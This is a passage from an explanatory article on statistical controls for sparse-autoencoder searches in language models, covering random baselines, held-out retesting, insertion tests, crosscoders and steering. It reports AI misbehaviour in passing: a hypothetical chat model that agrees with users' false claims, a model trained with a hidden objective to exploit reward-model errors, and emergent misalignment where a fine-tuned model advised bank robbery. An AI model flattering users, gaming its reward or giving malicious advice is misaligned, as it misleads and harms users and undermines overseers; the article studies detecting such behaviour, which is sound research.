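| Sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences (BERT) | All layers clearly better | No layer significantly better, though the later ones come closer |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences (BERT) | Large effects, strongest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
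| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160M) | Clearly better even before the first layer | Final layers better by about 25 standard deviations |

In the third task, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the test doesn't reject every result, and here it separated what the layers contribute from what was already in the embeddings.

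For parts of speech, the result shows only that training the other layers added too little grammatical information for the test to detect. Those layers may still contain such information because, as the paper points out, much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, they trained dictionaries on the trained model, the model before any training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings.

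They drew 100 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model label them. They then gave the model texts with some tokens highlighted, and it judged from the label whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest model studied, the AUC of these judgements was similar for trained and random networks.

Another version, a negative control for the score, gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so no latent could respond consistently to a word. The score fell almost to chance, which shows that the labelling model does not score every latent as interpretable.

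The similarity didn't hold for the smallest models, whose random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, one of a single-layer language model and one of a model trained on chess games, in which dictionaries for trained networks clearly did better.

Latents from random and trained networks differed even where their scores were similar. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. A latent that is active only on the word "bridge" and one that is active on any mention of a bridge can both score highly, because a short label predicts both well.

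A latent for the word "bridge" in a random network really does respond to that word, and its label is correct, so the result doesn't make the latents of a trained network false. But a latent's high score doesn't show that the model has learned something. Suppose that 90% of the latents that reflect something learned get a high score, and so do 85% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, a high score raises the probability that a latent reflects something learned from 50% to 51%, which makes it very weak evidence of learning.

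The invented team can use an untrained copy of its chat model in a similar way. The copy can't hold a conversation, but it can process the trained model's transcripts. A dictionary for the copy would probably contain a latent for the word "absolutely", and this latent would separate the two groups of replies about as well as latent B does. The team would then know that the text of the replies is enough to produce B's match.

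Whether the untrained copy counts as a negative control therefore depends on the claim. If the team claims that its model has learned to represent agreement, the copy can't contain a true finding. If the team claims only that some latent correlates with agreement, the latent for "absolutely" is a true finding in both networks.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A team can also keep the trained language model and randomize part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary dictionaries and three restricted kinds on the same data, mainly for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents. The first restricted kind had fixed random decoder directions. The second could adjust its random decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third had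 fixed random encoder weights, so training could change only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent became active.

The results for one common type of autoencoder, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
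| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how well the latent most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts by that concept. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for classification and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary on each. But the 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the nearly fixed one. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on both measures, and picking the best of three for each measure favours the baselines.

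Their appendix also contains significance tests for two models, three layers and two types of autoencoder. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. The dictionaries may be equally good in the other 19 comparisons, but three training runs per dictionary are too few to show that.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. In two of the three, training still sets the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept. So it's not surprising that latents with nearly fixed directions were about as easy to label as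 fully trained ones, with an average accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90 when a language model used the labels to predict activity. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The random encoder is the most informative baseline for a search. Its best single latent classified texts with an accuracy of 0.64, an improvement over guessing more than half as large as the trained dictionary's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will correlate with any concept by chance.

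Shuffling labels measures one kind of chance match, in which a latent matches because of which conversations happened to land in which group. Such a match disappears with new conversations. A random direction can also match because it happens to point slightly towards positive sentiment, which it will do on any set of reviews. More prompts wouldn't expose this second kind of match, but a comparison with equally many random directions would.

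Tests of single latents could miss concepts that a dictionary represents with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues argue that single latents are what matter, because researchers label and steer latents one at a time. They also tested classifiers that used five latents, and the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% worse than the trained dictionary. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against the method.

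### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it randomizes | Explanation it rules out if the real search clearly does better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which conversations count as agreeing | The match is a coincidence among many latents. |
| Random directions | The latents' directions | Any equally large set of directions would match as well. |
| Rotated activations | How the activations are oriented relative to the dictionary | Any set of directions with the same angles between them would match as well. |
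| Re-initialised layers | The weights of some layers | What the model computes before those layers is enough. |
| Untrained network | All weights | The text and the network's architecture are enough. |

The controls for random directions and rotated activations are closely related. If $R$ is a random rotation, a latent with encoder weights $w_i$ responds to the rotated activation $Rx$ with

$$w_i \cdot (Rx) = (R^{\top} w_i) \cdot x$$

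Rotating the activations is therefore the same as rotating all the latents together in the opposite direction. The control works only if the team keeps the old dictionary. If the team trained a new one on the rotated activations, it could learn rotated versions of the same directions, and the search would find the same latents.

Random latents also need to be active about as often as the real ones, because a rarely active latent can match a small set of prompts perfectly by luck. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained dictionary with a random one of the same size, about 131,000 latents, and the same overall sparsity. But the random dictionary uses a single activation threshold for all latents, while the trained one has a separate threshold for each. As a result, 11% of the random latents were never active on a sample of the data.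 *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each latent a control that is active equally often.

Shuffling and rotating need relatively little computation because they reuse the existing dictionary and take at most one pass through the model. A fair comparison with an untrained network requires a new dictionary for each set of random weights, because the existing one was made for different activations. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each dictionary. At that rate, the 19 random networks required for a p-value of 0.05 would take more than nine days, and dictionaries of a million latents would take longer.

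A random network also can't provide a p-value for an individual latent, since latent B has no counterpart in another network's dictionary. The team would have to compare a property of the whole search, such as the highest d or the number of latents with d above 0.5.

A latent can beat all five controls and still have the wrong label. For example, if the model has learned to represent an enthusiastic tone, a latent for that tone could beat them but be labeled "agreeing with a false claim".

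### From a control to an error rate

The team can estimate how many discoveries are due to chance by shuffling the labels and repeating the search. In the earlier example with Benjamini-Hochberg, 222 latents passed the screen. If an average of 22 latents pass the same threshold over many shuffles, about 10% of those 222 are probably due to chance.

The same calculation would be wrong for an untrained network. If a search of its latents returned 150 at the same threshold, many of them could be real matches with words that are common in agreeing replies. The result would be evidence that text alone can produce a long list of latents, but not that 150 of the 222 discoveries are false.

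The published results on random networks and random baselines don't give an error rate for searches either. Heap and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues labelled 200. The latents found by a search come from the top of a ranking, where the proportion of wrong labels may be quite different.

### Planting something to find

A search that returns nothing on a negative control may be working correctly, or it may be unable to find anything. A positive control, which contains a planted target that the search should find, distinguishes these two cases.

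The hypothetical team could add a sentence in French to the end of 500 randomly chosen replies and search for latents that separate these from the other 500. A large dictionary very probably has latents for French, so they should appear near the top of the results with the right label. If they don't, averaging activations over the whole reply may have diluted a signal present in only one sentence. Because the team chose the replies at random, a high-ranking latent that doesn't respond to anything about the added sentence is a false positive.

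In artificial data, researchers can plant every concept instead of just one. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-entry activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

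Real dictionaries may do better or worse, since real concepts, unlike the artificial directions, aren't independent of each other. But if a dictionary lacks a rare concept, a search for it still returns a ranked list with the closest latent at the top. No correction or set of extra prompts will remove this false lead, because it comes from a gap in the dictionary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) uses artificial data with 16,384 known directions. His dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, which he assumes will learn roughly the 4,096 most common directions. Searches for those directions are positive controls, and searches for the other 12,288 are negative controls. He also includes a perfect dictionary, built from the known directions, and three deliberately bad ones with random weights or shuffled directions.

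Chanin used these data to check the scores researchers use to compare dictionaries. One score measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after ablating the latents most associated with an irrelevant attribute, such as gender in a classifier for professions. When Chanin ablated many latents at once, dictionaries closer to the truth tended to get lower scores. In a separate test on a real language model, with 500 latents ablated, this score and a related one fell as the dictionaries were trained longer. A team that relied on either score could end up preferring an untrained dictionary.

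Planting a target in a real language model is more difficult. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching dictionary latents, searching the training data and provoking revealing behaviour from the model. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, didn't.

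The game shows that a search through latents can lead to a planted objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, but they could combine several methods, so we can infer little from that success rate about how often a promising latent is a wrong lead. To measure that, each team would have to record every latent it followed up, along with its label, before learning the answer. Even then, the organisers could confirm the right leads more easily than the wrong ones, because a latent unrelated to the planted objective might reflect something else the model had learned.

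## Retesting candidates on held-out prompts

The hypothetical team's search through 1,000 conversations produces 20 candidates. The team can't check these candidates on the same conversations, because it chose them for doing well there. If a latent did well by chance, the same chance pattern will affect any further test on that data.

### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis or double dipping, and *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) warned against it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which an experiment has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then group the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones became quieter. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because of a chance low reading, and their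 next reading would have been higher anyway.

Vul and colleagues (2009) found the same mistake behind many implausibly strong correlations between brain activity and personality. Researchers had picked the parts of a scan that correlated most with a trait, then reported the average correlation of those same parts. *The Failure of Blobology*, a polemic about brain imaging, describes one such correlation, a high one between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room.

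Researchers can easily double dip without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises an early study for disclosing that its authors chose the time windows after looking at the recordings. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first. A team that browses latents for weeks before running a test is in the same position.

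In the team's first 100 conversations, the best of a million null latents would have a correlation of about 0.46 with agreement. On 100 new conversations, the same latent has an expected correlation of zero and a 1 in 400 chance of exceeding 0.28.

### Why real associations shrink too

When a top-ranked latent has a real association, that association also tends to look stronger in the selection set than it is. The latent's observed d is its true d plus a sampling error, and latents with a positive error are more likely to reach the top of the ranking.

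Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the true d values of the million latents follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.05. With 1,000 conversations, the sampling error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.063. The expected true value $\delta$ of a latent with an observed value $d$ is then

$$E[\delta \mid d] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, d \approx 0.38\, d$$

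The top latent would have an observed d of about 0.39, but the team should expect only about 0.15 on new conversations, or 0.38 times the observed value. If the search used 10,000 conversations, that factor would rise to 0.86.

A strict threshold makes the exaggeration worse for weaker latents that pass it. With 100 conversations, the Bonferroni threshold for a million latents corresponds to an observed d of about 1.15, so a latent with a true d of 0.5 can pass only in a rare sample where its measured d is more than twice the true value.

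The team should therefore take its effect sizes from the held-out set, where the error is as likely to be negative as positive. Reporting only the candidates that pass the held-out test would bring back some of the bias, so the team should report the held-out d for all 20 candidates.

### Testing 20 candidates instead of a million

The held-out test needs a correction for only 20 candidates, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each. In the team's 400 held-out conversations, this corresponds to a d of about 0.28. If the team tested the whole dictionary there, a latent would need about 0.54. A latent with a true d of 0.5 passes the lower threshold about 98% of the time. (The team's plan is stricter and asks for an observed d of 0.5.)

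This correction is valid however the team chose its candidates, as long as it didn't use the held-out conversations to choose them. For example, the team could have ranked latents by three different scores or picked the ones whose labels sounded interesting.

The team also has to decide how to divide its 1,400 conversations. To become a candidate, a null or real latent has to be among the top 20 in the selection set, so a real latent must usually beat the 20th-strongest chance match. It must then pass the test on the held-out set. For latents with bell-shaped activations, the two requirements are roughly:

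| Selection set + held-out set | d of the 20th-strongest chance match | d needed on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| 200 + 1,200 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 700 + 700 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 + 400 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 1,200 + 200 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The larger number in each row limits what the team can find, so the planned division is about the best of the four, and an even split would be only slightly worse.

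If the behaviour is so rare that the team has only 50 examples, it may not be able to set any aside for retesting. It could instead divide them into five parts, choose latents on four and test them on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. But each round may choose different latents, so the result is better evidence about the reliability of the search than about any one latent.

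### Which prompts to keep together

Splitting the prompts at random isn't enough if some of them are related. Suppose the team made its 1,400 prompts from 20 templates, 70 from each, and the model always agrees with the user on ten of the templates and never on the other ten. If a latent responds to the wording of a single template, there is an even chance that the template is one on which the model agrees. In that case, the latent is active in 10% of the agreeing conversations and none of the others, which gives it a d of about 0.47.

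If the team divides the prompts at random, the held-out set will contain about 20 prompts from this template, and the latent will again have a d of about 0.47 and pass. The team would therefore confirm about half of all latents that respond to one template, although none of them is related to agreement. If the team instead keeps all prompts from a template in the same half, the latent will fail because it is inactive in the half without its template.

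The number of held-out templates also limits how small the p-value can be. With six held-out templates, three for each outcome, there are only 20 ways to assign the outcomes, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.05. To get below 0.0025, the team needs at least 12 held-out templates, split evenly between the outcomes, however many prompts it makes from each.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated dependent observations as independent. He suspected the same mistake in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure.

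Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a latent labelled "cryptographic keys" that would have passed a retest on a random split of their 300 prompts, because "the keys" would have appeared in both halves. Splitting by object would have put all 45 prompts containing "the keys" on one side.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on what the data contains. Prompts about the same false claim belong in the same set, as do passages from the same document and multiple replies to one prompt. If a language model wrote all the conversations, its characteristic phrasing will appear in both sets however the team splits them, and the only way to avoid this is to use prompts from another writer.

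### When a held-out set wears out

Suppose none of the 20 candidates passes. The team switches from mean to maximum activation, gets 20 new candidates and tests them on the same 400 conversations. After ten rounds in total, it has run 200 tests at a threshold of 0.0025. If the tests are independent and all the latents are null, the probability of at least one false positive has risen from 5% after the first round to 39%.

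Here the team could still count its tests and divide 0.05 by 200. But that correction is not enough if the team uses earlier results to build the next candidate. Suppose it takes 100 null latents and checks only whether each is more or less active in the agreeing half of the held-out set. It then reverses the sign of those that were less active and adds up all 100 activations. A typical latent has a chance correlation with agreement of only 0.04, but the sum has a correlation of about 0.37 on the held-out set and an expected correlation of zero on new prompts.

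In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to limit overfitting to held-out data that is used repeatedly. Researchers query the data through a program and never see it directly. If the held-out result is close to the selection-set result, the program returns the selection-set result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, so that researchers learn little about individual examples.

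A team studying a language model can usually write new prompts, and it should do so whenever someone has used the held-out ones to make a decision. Reading a few held-out conversations to improve a label counts as using them this way.

### Testing the label instead of the latent

Testing a latent's activations on held-out prompts does not show whether its label is right. Researchers can test the label directly if they state it as a claim that someone can check without the dictionary.

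Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed HypotheSAEs, a method that produces such claims by looking for properties of texts that predict a target, such as which headlines get more clicks. It trains a dictionary on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and then selects the latents that best predict the target. One way to select them is LASSO, a regression that gives most latents a weight of exactly zero. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate a selected latent with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference (*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, 2026).

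One such description is "mentions being surprised or shocked", which gives the hypothesis that headlines with this property get more clicks. To test it, a person or a language model can label new headlines by whether they mention surprise, and a researcher can compare the clicks of the two groups. If the latent actually responds to exclamation marks, its activations will still predict clicks on the new headlines, but the surprise labels may not.

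*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that its method beat others by at least 0.06 in F1 on artificial datasets with known answers. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false hypotheses. According to *Position*, the method also produced more statistically significant hypotheses than its competitors on real data, and human raters found them more helpful. Significance shows only that a hypothesis predicts the target, not that it identifies a cause. For example, headlines that mention surprise may get more clicks because they are also shorter or appear on a different part of the site.

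*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses such cases by including known variables in the selection step, so that a latent has to improve on the prediction those variables already give. The invented team could include reply length and claim topic, but this only helps with variables that someone thinks to include.

### What more prompts of the same kind can't show

If latent B's pattern holds in the 400 held-out conversations, B will be active in about 40 of them, all on the agreeing side. Its p-value will then be below one in a trillion, but its label could still be wrong.

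*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for latents that seem to represent reasoning. Several earlier studies looked for such latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But step-by-step solutions also tend to contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent for one of these words can separate the two kinds of text as well as a latent for reasoning can.

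Ma and colleagues cut 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 general web texts to 64 tokens each, and recorded each latent's maximum activation on each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d and kept the top 100, all of which also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test. They did this in 22 configurations covering six language models, several layers, two collections of reasoning texts and, in two cases, a different ranking score.

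In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04. With 2,000 texts and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the strongest match expected by chance would have a d of only about 0.18. Chance doesn't explain the larger values, so new texts from the same collections would presumably have confirmed nearly all the candidates.

### Inserting a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web texts that contained no reasoning. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, replacing random words, or inserting two-word sequences. For each latent, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest of the eight d values.

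| Increase in activation after insertion | Share of the top 100, across the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|
| d of at least 0.8 | 23% to 66% |
| d of at least 0.5 | 29% to 75% |
| d of at least 0.2 | 45% to 90% |

The first row is better evidence that a few words are enough, because the last row includes shifts as small as a d of 0.2. Ma and colleagues emphasize the last row, and their abstract describes its latents as "activating" after the insertion. In the eight other configurations, the share with a d of at least 0.2 ranged from 43% to 96%. The lowest shares came from the older Gemma 2 models, where the insertions typically had much weaker effects.

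Keeping the best of eight insertions is also selection, but it has little effect here. With 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is more than three standard deviations above zero, so a latent unaffected by the inserted words would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it in any of eight tries.

In the configuration that Ma and colleagues examined most closely, inserting the words into web text raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 of real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 in reasoning text. Ma and colleagues take the averages as a sign that the insertion reproduces the usual activations, but a few very high activations can dominate an average. The inserted words therefore account for much of the response in this configuration, though probably not all of it.

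The hypothetical team could run the same test on latent B by adding "You're absolutely right" to replies that correct the user, as in "You're absolutely right to ask, but the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon." If B is as active in these replies as in the agreeing ones, its label is wrong.

### Counterexamples for the rest

Some candidates hardly responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find counterexamples for each. The model looked at texts that activated the latent and guessed what pattern the latent responded to. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and rewrote reasoning texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning.

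A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text. A rewritten reasoning text counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. At the end, it judged whether the latent represented reasoning.

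The retest rejected all 248 latents from the main configurations, 236 of them with high confidence, and all 126 from the other configurations. One latent had seemed to respond to breaking a problem into parts, but it was also active on instructions for ironing a shirt's collar separately. Many others responded to phrases such as "First, I need to", whether the text was about arithmetic or baking a cake.

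### Why a dictionary might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours such latents. In a simplified model, they write the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and it is spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains a latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty, with strength $\lambda$, reduces every latent's activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps an activation of

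$$z_1 = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

For example, suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and there are 100 other directions. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75, so the cue keeps 56% of its squared length. The other part has the same total length, but its size along any one direction is typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25, so that part keeps about 0.24% of its squared length.

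This shows how a dictionary can lose a varied behaviour and keep the word that accompanies it. It doesn't show that this happened in the dictionaries Ma and colleagues studied, because the model assumes that reasoning has no regular structure apart from the cue. If some patterns of reasoning are common enough, training could produce latents for them.

### Are these criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues count a latent as a reasoning latent only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive when words typical of reasoning appear without any reasoning, and stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

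These are reasonable requirements for the claim that a latent represents reasoning. A latent that is active on ironing instructions and inactive on a reworded calculation misclassifies both. Lowering the standard would also make the claim less interesting, since few people doubt that some latents respond to the vocabulary of reasoning.

However, some of the published counterexamples are questionable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for pre-drilled holes near the edge to determine which board is the bottom piece. This seems to be simple reasoning. Some of the rewritten texts have the opposite problem. One was originally a plan for thinking through the ethics of AI, but the rewritten version only states that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a latent for deliberation should be inactive on it.

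Three successes in up to 50 attempts show that counterexamples exist, but not that they are common. A latent could classify 99% of ordinary text correctly and still fail when a language model searches for counterexamples. Running the same procedure on latents with undisputed labels, such as one for French, would provide a baseline. If Gemini also rejected most of those, its rejection of the reasoning latents would be weak evidence against them.

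The insertion results are therefore stronger evidence than the rejection of all 374 latents, because they don't depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as reasoning and they measure how large the response is. The rejections do show that labelling any of these latents "reasoning" would require further tests. A latent that fails the criteria could still help find texts likely to contain reasoning.

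Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations. The model may represent reasoning with many latents together, or with latents that respond partly to reasoning and partly to a phrase. (They also amplified three of the latents, which didn't improve the model's accuracy, but they don't treat this as a reliable test.)

### Trying other datasets

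Ma and colleagues had to construct texts that distinguish between two explanations. A simpler test is to repeat the search's final step on an existing dataset from a different source, where words and behaviour may correlate differently.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed why retesting matters, before researchers used sparse autoencoders on language models. The sentences from one dataset that most strongly activated a single BERT neuron often had an obvious theme, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, so a neuron with a complicated response can look simple in any one of them.

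Latents don't necessarily transfer better than neurons, even though they were supposed to be more specific. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one kind of data and tested them on data that differed in some way, for example in language. Classifiers based on latents had no consistent advantage over those trained directly on the model's activations.

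The hypothetical team could test its candidates on false claims about medicine, or on conversations in Spanish. Before testing, it should write down what each label predicts. For example, a latent for agreeing with false claims should also be active when the model agrees that vaccines contain microchips. If the latent is active only when the model agrees with false claims about geography, it may be a narrower latent rather than a false discovery, but the team has to test that narrower label as a new hypothesis on new prompts.

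### Trying other dictionaries

A candidate can also depend partly on the particular dictionary. Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights. For a Llama model, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of their latents.

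Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published this month, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one so that the directions in each pair were as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For two types of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

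| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings (ReLU / BatchTopK) | Shared (ReLU / BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% / 67% | 28% / 2% |
| 25 million | 83% / 80% | 41% / 17% |
| 50 million | 85% / 83% | 47% / 29% |

The weaker criterion can be misleading. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, automatic labels described the first latent as responding to medical words, especially about cancer, and the second as responding to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same latent number in both dictionaries, such as 1507. This would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, dictionaries with different starting weights would probably share even fewer latents.

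The usual quality scores don't reveal these differences. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest one, and their best single latents were often about as good at classifying texts by a given concept. Searching two of these dictionaries could therefore turn up equally strong candidates that respond to different things.

Even when overlap is low, the unshared latents may still be meaningful as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that latents that change with the random initialization carry little predictive information individually, but form groups that cover the same directions each time. The dictionaries then differ mainly in how they divide those directions among latents. Researchers who can't find a candidate in a second dictionary should therefore also check whether a few latents there jointly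 predict its activation.

If a team trains a second dictionary and finds a latent that is active on the same conversations as its candidate, the candidate probably isn't a quirk of the first training run. The team has to use new conversations for this comparison, because two similar latents will share any chance match on the old ones. Finding no counterpart is only weak evidence against the candidate, since many latents have none.

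Successful replication in other dictionaries doesn't confirm the label either. Many dictionaries probably have a latent for enthusiastic openings, so latent B could appear in each of them with the same wrong label.

### An error that every new prompt repeats

Sometimes the way a dictionary was trained leads to the same false conclusion on any set of prompts. This happened with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector is nearly zero in length, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

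*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these chat-only latents to the training loss. The usual sparsity penalty applies to a latent's contribution to each model. In a simplified case, it reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, as it does for the cue in Ma and colleagues' model. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The latent then contributes 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so the concept looks absent from the base model when it is only weaker there.

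Minder and colleagues also found that the crosscoder sometimes used a separate latent for each model to represent a concept they shared. Such a latent can look chat-only even if the concept is equally strong in both models.

If the invented team used such a crosscoder to ask whether chat training had introduced the model's habit of agreeing with false claims, it might find a chat-only latent that is active whenever the model agrees. The latent would still look chat-only on a thousand new conversations, because the length of its decoder direction doesn't depend on the prompts. The team would have to check the base model's activations for the concept. Minder and colleagues did this by measuring how much of those activations each supposedly chat-only latent could explain. They also largely avoided the problem by training crosscoders with a BatchTopK rule, which limits the number of active latents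 without penalizing the size of their contributions.

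## Testing selected latents by intervention

Suppose one of the hypothetical team's 20 candidates, latent C, passes every test on held-out conversations. To find out whether C helps make the model agree with false claims, the team still has to change C and observe what the model does.

Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, usually at every token:

$$x' = x + s\,d_i$$

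The number $s$ is the steering strength. Ablation subtracts whatever the latent is contributing at that moment:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

If C helps produce agreement, the model should agree more often when the team steers with C, and correct users more often when the team ablates it. Steering shows what the model does when C is stronger than usual, while ablation shows whether the model's normal behaviour depends on C.

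Ablation and steering can give different results for the same latent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial network in which some pairs of concepts point in opposite directions. A single latent lay along the line that two such concepts share, but it was active for only one of them because activations can't be negative. For the other concept, ablating the latent had no effect, while steering along the same line had a strong and specific effect. A team that tries both interventions and reports whichever worked therefore has two chances of success.

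### Steering a thousand latents is another search

A team that steers many latents and keeps the best one has run a second search, with its own multiple comparisons problem.

Suppose a model agrees with 10% of the false claims in a set of prompts, and researchers steer it with 1,000 latents that have no effect on agreement. With 100 replies per latent, the best latent will seem to raise the rate to about 21%. If they try 15 strengths for each latent and keep the best result, the highest rate will be about 23%. On new replies, the rate will fall back to 10%.

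More replies would fix that. A harder problem is that any large change to the activations affects the model's behavior. If the team adds enough of a latent for cooking, the model may lose track of the user's claim and fail to correct it. At some strength, many latents might therefore "cause" agreement, much as nearly every latent correlates at least slightly with agreement in a large enough sample. The team should therefore check whether C has a larger effect than other latents at the same strength.

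### How OpenAI found latent #10

The best-known search of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance recommended bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

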